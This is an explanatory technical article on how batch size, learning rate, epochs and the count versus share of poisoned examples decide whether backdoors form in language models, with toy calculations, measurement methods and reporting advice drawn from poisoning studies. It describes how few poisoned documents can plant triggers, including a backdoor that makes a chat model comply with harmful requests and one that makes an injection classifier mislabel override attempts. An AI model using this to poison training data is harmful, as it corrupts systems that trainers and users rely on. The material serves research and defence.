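# How training hyperparameters affect whether backdoors and data poisoning succeed

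## How a model learns a trigger from poisoned examples

Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that a machine-learning model behaves in ways its trainer did not intend. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later, and attacks on image classifiers and language models came after that. Whether poisoning works depends on the poisoned data and on the hyperparameters, which are settings the trainer chooses before a run starts, such as how many examples to process at once, how large a correction to make each time, and how many times to go through the data.

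### Two kinds of poisoning

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's quality on everything. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because a bad enough model is effectively unavailable for use. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the poisoner gives training examples wrong labels. Serious harm may require poisoning a large percentage of the data, and the harm is easy to notice because accuracy and the other standard scores drop.

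A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input and stays hidden otherwise. The output that the poisoned examples tie to the trigger is the target output. In BadNets, the 2017 experiment that introduced the method, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to one chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned other images with the patch to that class too. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same line between label flipping, which degrades overall performance, and backdoors, which preserve clean accuracy: the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. (There is also targeted poisoning, which changes the answer on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.)

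From here on, we use a harmless backdoor as the example. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They chose this behaviour partly because it is easy to check which language a text is in, and because the result doesn't depend much on how capable the model is. Clean examples are ordinary English text without the phrase, while poisoned examples contain the phrase and continue in German.

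### One training step

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. To adjust the weights during training, the training program first computes a loss for each example, a single number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. Moving the weights a small distance against the gradient lowers the loss on that example.

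Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every move would be slow. The program instead takes a batch, a small and usually random set of examples, and averages their gradients:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the learning rate as a multiplier that controls how far each weight goes up or down. The batch size is the number of examples used in each training step. An epoch is one pass through the entire training set, and most fine-tuning runs last a few epochs.

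The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above describes the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers mostly train language models with AdamW or a similar optimizer, which keeps a running record of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight separately. The arithmetic in this section, which is exact for SGD, therefore applies only roughly to AdamW.

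Developers generally train a language model in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on far fewer examples, such as questions with good answers. The update has the same form in both stages, and poison can enter at either. Souly and colleagues planted the German switch in both stages. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved checkpoints, and they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 questions and answers.

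To find what a single poisoned example can do, write the average out as a sum. With *w* for the old weights, *w*′ for the new ones, η for the learning rate, B for the batch size and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the gradients of the B examples:

*w*′ = *w* − (η / B) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + …)

If the first example is poisoned, it contributes only −(η / B) × *g*₁ to this step. Its gradient is scaled by η / B, the same as the gradient of each clean example in the batch. The example is used once per epoch, each time with a somewhat different gradient because the model's weights have changed.

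### Ten poisoned examples in ten thousand

Take a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, with a batch size of 32 and three epochs.

| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count (distinct poisoned examples) | given | 10 |
| Poison fraction (share of all examples) | 10 / 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Exposures (passes of one poisoned example through training) | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| Steps per epoch | 10,000 / 32 = 312.5 | about 313 |
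| Steps in the whole run | 313 × 3 | 939 |
| Weight of one poisoned example in a step | η / 32 | about 0.03 η |

The half step is a last batch of only 16 examples. Some training programs drop it, which makes 312 steps.

A poisoned update is an optimizer step whose batch contains at least one poisoned example. This run can have at most 30 poisoned updates, about 3% of its steps, and it has fewer if any batch contains more than one poisoned example. Training for more epochs would add exposures without changing the poison fraction of 0.1%. Adding another 10,000 clean examples would halve that fraction, but the model would still have 30 exposures. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples the model saw predicted success much better than the poison fraction did.

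Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, use the same mix of 10 poisoned examples in 10,000 to explain why batch size might matter. At a batch size of 1, ten steps in each epoch use only a poisoned example. At a batch size of 32, each poisoned example shares its step with 31 others, nearly all of them clean.

### Why so few examples can be enough

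A model can learn a trigger even when only one training example in a thousand is poisoned, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger phrase and so do hardly anything to counteract the poisoned ones. The same proportion would be too small to teach the model many other kinds of error. For example, ten examples with the wrong capital for France are unlikely to have much effect against a few hundred with the right one, because the two groups push the same association in opposite directions.

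A toy model makes this exact. Suppose only two weights decide whether the output is German: a base weight *b*, which acts on every input, and a trigger weight *v*, which acts only when the phrase is present. Let *t* be 1 if the phrase is there and 0 if not, let *y* be 1 if the correct output is German and 0 if English, and let the probability *p* of German be the logistic function of *b* + *v* × *t*. For the usual log loss, the gradient with respect to *v* is

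(*p* − *y*) × *t*

For each of the 9,990 clean examples, *t* is 0, so the gradient on *v* is zero. For a poisoned example, *t* and *y* are both 1, and the gradient is −(1 − *p*), which is close to −1 early in training, when the model almost never writes German. Each exposure therefore raises *v* by nearly η / 32. Thirty exposures raise it by up to 0.94 η, and no clean example lowers it. Clean and poisoned examples push the base weight *b* in opposite directions, but the clean examples have a much larger total effect, so German stays rare without the phrase. As *v* grows, *p* approaches 1 on the poisoned examples and their gradients shrink.

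In a real language model, a phrase acts through many weights that it shares with other words, so training on clean text changes those weights too. The toy model is more accurate when the phrase has less in common with the clean text. Wang and colleagues tested this on models that write short summaries of program code, using 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, a batch size of 4 and ten epochs. They repeated the run with 96 different trigger words, all fairly rare in the training data, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the target output. Rarer words tended to give a higher ASR, but the correlations between word frequency and ASR were modest (−0.22, −0.11 and −0.40 for the three models), and the second was not statistically significant. In that second model, CodeT5+, the ASR was above 88% for all 96 words, which left little variation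 for rarity to explain. Ten poisoned examples in 10,000 can therefore be enough, at least when the model sees each one ten times.

Consistency also helps the model learn the trigger. The phrase comes with German in every poisoned example, so the gradients from these examples point in roughly the same direction and add up, while those from random labelling mistakes partly cancel. Wang and colleagues found that, at the same poison fraction, a trigger succeeded more often when it was identical in all poisoned examples than when its wording varied.

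In the toy example's poisoned data, the phrase always appears with some kind of task, so the model could learn to answer in German when it sees the task rather than the phrase. Clean examples of the same task, without the phrase and answered in English, teach the model to link German to the phrase. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes cases where the backdoor hardly forms until the training data includes such examples.

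The smallest effective numbers of poisoned examples come from image classifiers. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, and left the labels correct. They counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points. This is a weaker test than attack success, since a rise of ten points often leaves the final answer unchanged. With a strong pattern spread over the whole image, one to three training examples were enough to increase the count markedly. Models generally learned small, localised patterns less easily. Accuracy on images with the pattern fell noticeably further only at around 10 to 100 examples. With natural features, such as an autumn setting in photographs,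 ten examples had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

The optimizer learns a trigger the same way it learns any other feature. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without outside knowledge of what natural images look like, a trigger is indistinguishable from the features already in the data. Often it is just a feature that is easy to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine backdoor attacks. In all nine, the loss dropped much faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones in the first few epochs.

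Some theory suggests that a backdoor can work with a weaker trigger when the network can form new features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a very small model, in which one artificial neuron separates two clouds of points after a poisoner has shifted and relabelled a fraction of one cloud. If the neuron can only reweight fixed features, cutting the poison fraction a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can also form a feature that detects the trigger, the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. The calculation assumes that this feature aligns with the trigger as closely as possible. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the weights by gradient descent, the alignment reached 60% to 95% of that ideal. Networks trained on standard image sets also needed weaker triggers when they could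 learn features.

### Why ordinary test scores barely move

Standard test sets don't contain the trigger. In the toy model, an input without the phrase has *t* = 0, so *v* has no effect on the output, whatever its size. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) points out that a trainer who watches accuracy will therefore see low error on fresh clean data, as well as on the poisoned training set, because the model has learned the poison too.

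In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean accuracy changes only with the square of the poison fraction, because the first-order change moves the safety margins of the two clean classes by equal amounts in opposite directions. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the square is one in a million. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports a related result for a broader family of simple classifiers, in which clean accuracy and ASR depend on two separate quantities: how well the trained weights line up with the genuine signal, and how well they line up with the trigger.

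Poisoning barely changed performance on clean inputs in two studies. Yang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, with between 0 and 1,000 patterned images, and clean test accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 89.3%. Souly and colleagues ran common language benchmarks on one of the Pythia models they had poisoned to switch to German. It scored 68.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 68.5% for the clean model, and the largest change on any benchmark was a drop of one point.

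This comparison is less reliable after fine-tuning, because the clean part of the data can change the scores by itself. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. On 100 ARC-Easy questions, the original model got 95% right, the poisoned model 75%, and the model fine-tuned without poison 50%, so a trainer who took a drop in scores as a sign of poison would have been more suspicious of the unpoisoned model.

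### Who controls what

The poisoner usually controls some of the data and nothing else. Wang and colleagues assume a poisoner who can get altered code into public repositories but has no access to the model or the training process. Souly and colleagues assume one who can modify a fixed number of examples. In both cases the poisoner influences the number of poisoned examples, but the trainer determines what fraction of the data they make up by deciding how much other data to use. The trainer also picks the batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and optimizer, normally without knowing that any of the data is poisoned.

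Some attackers control more than the training data. NIST lists attackers who control the model's weights or the training program's source code, which can happen when a company outsources its training. Customers of fine-tuning services have less control, but they may set some hyperparameters as well as upload the data. Souly and colleagues, for example, fixed the batch size and scaled the learning rate in their GPT-3.5-turbo runs, although OpenAI does not publish the rest of the procedure.

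In a controlled experiment, the researcher both poisons the data and chooses the training settings, which affects how well the results apply to other training runs. Wang and colleagues chose a default batch size of 1 partly because it gave the highest ASR. Someone who trains on unvetted data at a batch size of 32 could get a different ASR, even with the same ten poisoned examples in the set.

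## Measuring whether the trigger was learned, and comparing runs fairly

A high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a trigger. If a backdoor is meant to make the model answer in German, a model that answers everything in German has an ASR of 100%. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to test the model on clean inputs and on near-triggers, which are phrases that resemble the trigger.

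### Four rates

Wang and colleagues use one formula for two of the rates. For any set D of test inputs,

Rate(D) = inputs in D that produce the target output / all inputs in D

If D contains inputs with the trigger, this is the ASR. If D contains clean inputs, it is the false trigger rate. The other two rates count normal behaviour instead:

clean accuracy = clean inputs with a normal output / all clean inputs

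near-trigger accuracy = near-trigger inputs with a normal output / all near-trigger inputs

Suppose that a model with the German backdoor gives the following outputs (the numbers are invented):

| Input | German | Normal English | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger phrase | 184 | 13 | 3 | 200 |
| With a similar phrase | 30 | 168 | 2 | 200 |
| With no such phrase | 4 | 990 | 6 | 1,000 |

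The ASR is 92% (184/200), near-trigger accuracy is 84% (168/200), clean accuracy is 99% (990/1,000) and the false trigger rate is 0.4% (4/1,000). Clean accuracy and the false trigger rate add up to 99.4% because the other six clean inputs produced garbled text. In Souly and colleagues' language experiments, the two add up to 100% because any output that stays in the original language counts as normal.

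Each rate can look perfect in a model without a precise backdoor. The model that always answers in German has an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy is zero. An unpoisoned model can have perfect clean accuracy, perfect near-trigger accuracy and no false triggers, with an ASR of zero. A model that switches to German after any odd phrase scores well on ASR, clean accuracy and false triggers, and only its near-trigger accuracy is poor. Souly and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect when they trained Pythia on a few batches containing only poisoned examples. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, while clean accuracy did not change.

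Near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which near-triggers the experimenter picks. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to override a model's instructions. Lelle used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. The trigger was a citation of one numbered internet standard (an RFC), and the target output was the "harmless" label. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs produced the target output 96% of the time, while similar citations of other organisations' standards did so 17% of the time. Testing only other RFCs would therefore give a near-trigger accuracy of 4%, and testing only the other organisations' standards would give 83%. A different base model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned to respond to the ordinary word that opened the citation. It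 seems safest to vary each part of the trigger separately.

### Target outputs without a backdoor

Some inputs would produce the target output even without the trigger. In a classification task, an experimenter should leave out test inputs whose correct label is already the target. Otherwise a perfectly accurate unpoisoned model would have an ASR of 50% on a test set split evenly between two classes. *BITE* (2022), a paper on text triggers, leaves these inputs out.

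The trigger can also change the answer by itself. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested triggers that rewrite a whole sentence in a particular style. On film reviews rewritten as poetry, a classifier trained only on clean data already gave the target label 79% of the time, compared with 93% for a poisoned one. Some of the rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had changed meaning, so that the target label was now correct. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting this baseline:

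ASR difference = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of a clean model |

The poetry style then scores only 14 points. A simpler trigger of inserted words scores 91, because the clean model's ASR was 9%. We would drop the absolute value because it hides any case where poisoning lowered the ASR.

Clarke and colleagues needed a more elaborate correction when they tested whether the model had learned to prefer owls, because the original model already named the owl more often after some names than others. For prompts with the trigger name, they measured how much more often the model named the owl than before training, then subtracted the average increase for prompts with other names.

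Small samples also make measured rates uncertain. Clarke and colleagues' German experiments used 50 responses per condition, so each response changes the measured rate by two percentage points. A measured rate of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%, and zero German responses out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The uncertainty is probably larger than this because the 50 responses come from ten questions asked five times each. Measuring rare false triggers requires a much larger test set. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 test inputs, so a single false activation is a rate of 0.01%.

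ASR is also a blunt way to compare runs that all fail. If a classifier always outputs its likeliest class, the probability of the target can rise from 1% to 40% without moving ASR from zero. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a method for detecting backdoors, replaces the yes-or-no count with a score for each input:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × δ))

Here δ is the probability of the target class minus the probability of the most likely other class, and λ sets how sharply the score changes around δ = 0. The average score can rise before ASR does. It approaches ASR as λ grows and is 0.5 for every model at λ = 0, so a report that uses the score has to state λ.

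### Open-ended text

When a model writes free text, researchers have to decide what counts as the target output. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by making the target one fixed sentence, which an unpoisoned model would almost never write by chance.

Souly and colleagues had no fixed sentence to look for in their largest experiments, where the backdoor made models write gibberish. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens (words or word fragments), where each *p* is the probability of a token given the ones before it,

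perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) )

with the sum running over all N tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Souly and colleagues generated continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as success because the text was then noticeably degraded. Their successful runs ended with rises above 200, so the exact threshold made little difference to the final results.

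Perplexity wouldn't detect every backdoor. Fluent German is fairly predictable to a model trained on German, and text that repeats one word can have very low perplexity. The average also doesn't show how often the backdoor works, because a rise of 60 in every continuation gives the same average increase as a rise of 600 in one continuation out of ten.

To measure language switching, Clarke and colleagues used a program that identifies languages. It was wrong in at least one experiment, with five trigger names and five languages, where the responses it labelled Swahili were repetitive text. Clarke and colleagues also had another language model check samples for coherence in every German run whose rate with the trigger ever rose above 10%.

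Experimenters often ask a language model to judge behaviours that simple rules can't identify. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a response complied with a harmful request. Clarke and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify responses in the persona of someone from the 19th century, then audited 220 of its positive verdicts by hand. The main rater found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. On a subsample of 40, that rater accepted 47.5% and a stricter second rater accepted 27.5%. In the experiments that varied the poison fraction, the judge's highest average persona rate for the audited model was 47.8%, which would fall to about 27% if the main rater's 55.5% applied equally to all positive verdicts. Much of what the main rater rejected was archaic fragments, which appeared only after the trigger name. The judge therefore overestimated how well the model had learned the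 persona, but the link to the trigger was real.

Unclear outputs also need a scoring rule. Lelle counts a response with neither label as an error, and therefore as a successful attack when the trigger is present. Under this rule, a model that gave neither label whenever it saw the trigger would get a high ASR without ever producing the target output.

ASR also depends on the decoding settings, especially for weak backdoors. At higher temperatures, a model chooses less probable words more often. At a poison fraction of 0.05%, Wang and colleagues nearly halved the ASR of two triggers in one model by raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2. At poison fractions of 0.5% and above, the ASR stayed over 94% at every temperature they tested.

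Reporting each run's best epoch can inflate the measured rate. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, Clarke and colleagues' German rate averaged 86.7% at each run's best epoch and 72.0% at the end of training. Picking the best epoch also raises the rate for models trained only on clean examples. In the misalignment experiment, these models gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time at their best epoch, compared with 4.3% for the original model. A fair comparison therefore uses the same rule to choose the checkpoint for every run, including the clean ones.

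### Settings that change together

Even with good measurements, two runs that differ in one setting usually differ in something else. With N training examples, k of them poisoned, a batch size of B and E epochs,

steps = E × N / B

exposures = E × k

Batch size appears in the formula for steps but not in the one for exposures. Take the earlier set of 10,000 examples with 10 poisoned, and suppose an experimenter wants to compare batch sizes of 4 and 32:

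| Run | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Exposures | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 10,000 | 4 | 3 | 30 | 7,500 |
| Large batch, equal exposures | 10,000 | 32 | 3 | 30 | 939 |
| Large batch, equal steps | 10,000 | 32 | 24 | 240 | 7,512 |
| Large batch, both equal | 80,000 | 32 | 3 | 30 | 7,500 |

Each step has k × B / N exposures, so a larger batch can't match the small one on both steps and exposures with the same data. The run in the last row matches both only because it has eight times as many clean examples. The experimenter should run at least the equal-exposure and equal-step versions. If the trigger fails in both, a shortage of steps doesn't explain the failure. If it succeeds only with equal steps, the cause could be the extra steps or the eightfold exposures, and the run on 80,000 examples can help separate the two.

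Wang and colleagues compared batch sizes at a fixed ten epochs. Every run therefore used each example ten times, but the number of steps fell from 100,000 at a batch size of 1 to about 3,130 at 32. Ordinary performance suffered at the larger batch sizes, as measured by BLEU-4, which scores how much a summary overlaps with summaries that people wrote. At a batch size of 32, one model, PLBART, scored only 2.7, compared with 18.3 on clean data with the default settings. PLBART had barely learned to summarise code, so its failure to learn the trigger is little evidence that larger batches hinder backdoors in particular. The other two models stayed above 17, which makes undertraining a weaker explanation for their results.

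Adding clean data at a fixed number of epochs also adds steps, and it stretches the learning-rate schedule if the rate falls gradually over the whole run. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples could strengthen a backdoor, so they had to show that the extra steps weren't responsible. They trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, as many as their largest mixture took, and it still gave no German answers. The two runs had the same number of steps, but the poisoned-only run had about 1,050,000 exposures to poisoned examples, compared with 50,000 for the mixture. They acknowledge that they did not repeat the control for the smaller mixtures.

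Lelle fixed the number of steps at 200 and added poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones instead of replacing any, to keep exposure to clean data constant. The number of distinct clean examples does stay constant, but the poisoned examples take up places in a fixed number of batches, so the model sees clean examples less often. With 50 poisoned examples, it makes about 8% fewer passes over the clean examples than with none. This difference is small but would grow with the number of poisoned examples.

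Differences in learning rate can confound comparisons between checkpoints. Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had already seen more clean text was harder to poison, so they poisoned Pythia from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps. The learning rate in the original run was lower at the later checkpoints, so they used the rate from step 142,000 for all three. This isolates the effect of the earlier clean data. They also repeated the test at the original rates, which are closer to what would happen in practice.

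Cutting the poison fraction in a dataset of fixed size also cuts the poison count. Going from 0.1% to 0.05% of 10,000 examples, for instance, means going from 10 poisoned examples to 5. An experimenter can separate fraction from count with a grid of runs, using 10 and 20 poisoned examples in datasets of 10,000 and 20,000 examples in total. The runs with 10 in 10,000 and 20 in 20,000 have the same fraction, while those with 10 in 10,000 and 10 in 20,000 have the same count. The runs on 20,000 examples still take twice as many steps per epoch, so the experimenter also needs to control for the number of steps.

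In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. In pretraining, they compared runs at the point where each had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In the Llama fine-tuning data, for every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, they included one without the trigger and with a refusal. This complicates the comparison, because raising the poison count also raised the number of clean examples that contrast with the poison, and those examples can affect whether the model learns the trigger.

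Matching runs on training loss does not replace these controls. Ten poisoned examples hardly affect an average over 10,000, so two runs can have nearly equal loss and very different ASRs.

### Several seeds near a threshold

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It can determine the order of the data, the starting values of new weights and which examples get poisoned. The seed can decide whether the model learns the trigger when the amount of poison is near the minimum needed, but it may hardly matter when the amount is far above or below that.

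Lelle began with one run at each poison count and got an ASR of 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. Three runs at each count from 15 to 24 showed a more gradual rise than the single runs suggested, with a mean ASR of 31% at 15 examples, 73% at 20 and 94% at 24. The rise was uneven, and at 22 examples the mean was only 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Lelle attributes the spread to which examples were poisoned. That may be right, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the data order, so the runs can't show which of the three was responsible. Varying one while holding the other two fixed would isolate its effect.

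*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar illusion in language models of increasing size. When runs split into successes and failures, the most common result can jump from failure to success even though the probability of success rises only gradually. A single run, or the average of a few, is usually close to the most common result. Reporting both the share of runs that succeeded and how well those runs did is more informative.

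A median can hide the split between runs that learned the trigger and runs that didn't. Clarke and colleagues trained three models on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples with a batch size of 128, and their highest German rates were 30%, 0% and 0%. The median is zero, although one model partly learned the trigger. With a batch size of 256, the rates were 24%, 2% and 24%, so the median of 24% hides the run that nearly failed. Averages were unstable too. Other runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and a batch size of 128 averaged 21.3% in a set of three and 3% in a set of two.

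Even with five seeds, the median ASR can depend on a single run. If five runs have ASRs of 95%, 94%, 93%, 2% and 1%, the median is 93%, but if one more run had failed, it would be about 2%. Souly and colleagues highlight the median of five runs in their Llama experiments, but they also plot every run, so any split is visible. With GPT-3.5-turbo they mostly did one or two runs per setting, and on their smaller datasets they added a third where results varied most, around 30 to 60 poisoned examples. Adding runs near the threshold is sensible, provided that the report includes all of them.

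The number of seeds needed depends on the question. If a backdoor forms in one run out of five on average, three runs will all miss it 51% of the time (0.8³), and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If three out of three runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, found runs that either worked or collapsed. It used three to six seeds per setting and calls three "a low bar". In one setting, a collapse appeared only in the last batch of runs.

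### What a report should state

- The poison count and the clean count, whether the poisoned examples replaced clean ones, and how closely the clean examples resemble them.
- Batch size, epochs, total steps, exposures, optimizer, and the learning rate with its schedule.
- All four rates, the number of test inputs behind each, the kinds of near-trigger, and the same rates for a model trained without poison.
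- The rule or judge that identifies the target output, the treatment of unclear outputs, the temperature, and the result of any audit by hand.
- Whether the rates come from the end of training or from the best checkpoint.
- The result of every run, what the seed controlled, and the reason for leaving out any run.

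## Number or share of poisoned examples

People who train on unvetted data can rarely measure how much of it is poisoned, but they may be able to guess the number or share of poisoned examples. Adding clean data protects the model if a backdoor needs a certain share of the data to be poisoned, but not if it needs a certain number of poisoned examples. In the second case, a larger dataset is riskier because attackers have more opportunities to insert poisoned examples.

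In theory, either the number or the share of poisoned examples could matter more, depending on the kind of poisoning. If 1% of the answers to one question are wrong, the log loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1%. This is true whether the data contains 10 wrong answers among 1,000 or 1,000 among 100,000, so only the share matters. In the toy model of the German backdoor, by contrast, the trigger weight grew with the number of exposures, regardless of the amount of clean data. Real models are more complicated, so we can only learn from experiments how much clean data weakens a trigger.

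### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

In the largest experiment on this question, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, for eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, with three seeds each. The documents linked a trigger to gibberish.

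The backdoor formed in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but in none of them with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result hardly changed even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

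The required number may still differ between models. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so one model size might need 120 and another 240. Clean data also increased with model size in the main comparison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset any dilution by the extra clean text. The runs on half and twice the usual data are some evidence against this, because they varied the clean text fourfold at a fixed model size and the outcome was again similar. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models were not tested this way.

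Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, for 300 steps and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples, although the attack required more of them when they were packed densely into batches.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

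Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch at a batch size of 32 to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR at a given poison count. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues can't say why, because the learning rate, fine-tuning method and model size might all differ.

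The attack that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German passed an attack success rate of 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Applying a 5% threshold from the smallest dataset to the largest would give 5,000 poisoned examples, far more than were needed.

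Souly and colleagues then looked for equations that describe these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out combinations of operations such as multiplication and exponentiation and keeps simple formulas that fit the data. For Llama, with *b* poisoned examples among *n* in total, it produced

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−(0.86^*b*))

To work this out for 20 poisoned examples, start with the inner power: 0.86²⁰ is about 0.049. With 1,000 examples in total, 1,000^(−0.049) is about 0.71, and multiplying by 0.86 gives an ASR of 61%. With 100,000 examples, 100,000^(−0.049) is about 0.57, which gives 49%. Other values follow in the same way:

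| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

According to this equation, the amount of clean data matters when there are few poisoned examples and makes almost no difference once there are enough of them. The ASR stays the same if 0.86^*b* × log *n* stays the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log *n* by 5/3, and about 3.4 extra poisoned examples offset that, whatever the ASR. The number of poisoned examples needed to maintain a given ASR therefore grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. The equation for Pythia doesn't contain *n*.

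Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the exact form of these equations. Many formulas behave alike within the range they tested, and leaving out a few runs, or allowing the program a different set of operations, can lead to another formula. A comparison with their own results supports the warning. The Llama equation can never give an ASR above 86%, but one of their models, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, reached 96%. For the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo they give

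ASR = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*b*)

With *n* = 1,000, this formula reaches 80% at 32 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. Rounding may explain the gap, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 raises the result to 54. Either way, a formula this sensitive to a second decimal place isn't suitable for deciding how much poison is safe. The equations also have no term for the learning rate, although both models needed more poisoned examples when it was lower.

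### Twenty poisoned examples among 454,451

Wang and colleagues tested much sparser poisoning in models that summarise code. They first used 10,000 training examples and varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 10%, with a default batch size of 1 and ten epochs. They tested three models and three kinds of trigger: one that was identical in every poisoned example, one that varied by fixed rules, and one that a language model wrote afresh each time. A single poisoned example never worked. Ten gave an ASR above 80% in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger, and most of the increase in ASR came between three and nine examples. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, so this part of the study can't separate their effects.

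The second part can. Wang and colleagues kept 20 poisoned examples and increased the dataset from 100,000 to 300,000, then to the full 454,451. One model, PLBART, had an ASR of zero from 100,000 upwards. The other two gave these results:

| Model and trigger | ASR with 100,000 to 300,000 examples | ASR with 454,451 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, identical | above 70% | 2.2% |
| CodeT5+, identical | above 60% | 2.9% |
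| CodeT5, varied by rule | mostly above 50%, but 10% at 250,000 | 14.1% |
| CodeT5+, varied by rule | mostly above 50%, but 10% at 300,000 | 0.2% |
| CodeT5, written afresh | above 50% below 250,000, under 2% at 300,000 | 0% |
| CodeT5+, written afresh | above 50% below 250,000, 49% at 300,000 | 0.02% |

The share of poisoned examples is a poor predictor here. At a share of 0.01%, one poisoned example among 10,000 had no effect, while 20 among 200,000 produced a working backdoor with all three kinds of trigger. The number doesn't predict the outcome by itself either. The same 20 examples worked more than 60% of the time in a dataset of 300,000 but less than 3% of the time in one of 450,000.

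Wang and colleagues count the runs on the full dataset as successful backdoors. An unpoisoned model would almost never write the target sentence, so an ASR of 2% does show that the model learned something about the trigger, but the backdoor is very weak. We take this as evidence that 20 poisoned examples are enough in a dataset of 300,000, for some triggers and some models, and barely enough or not enough in one of 454,451.

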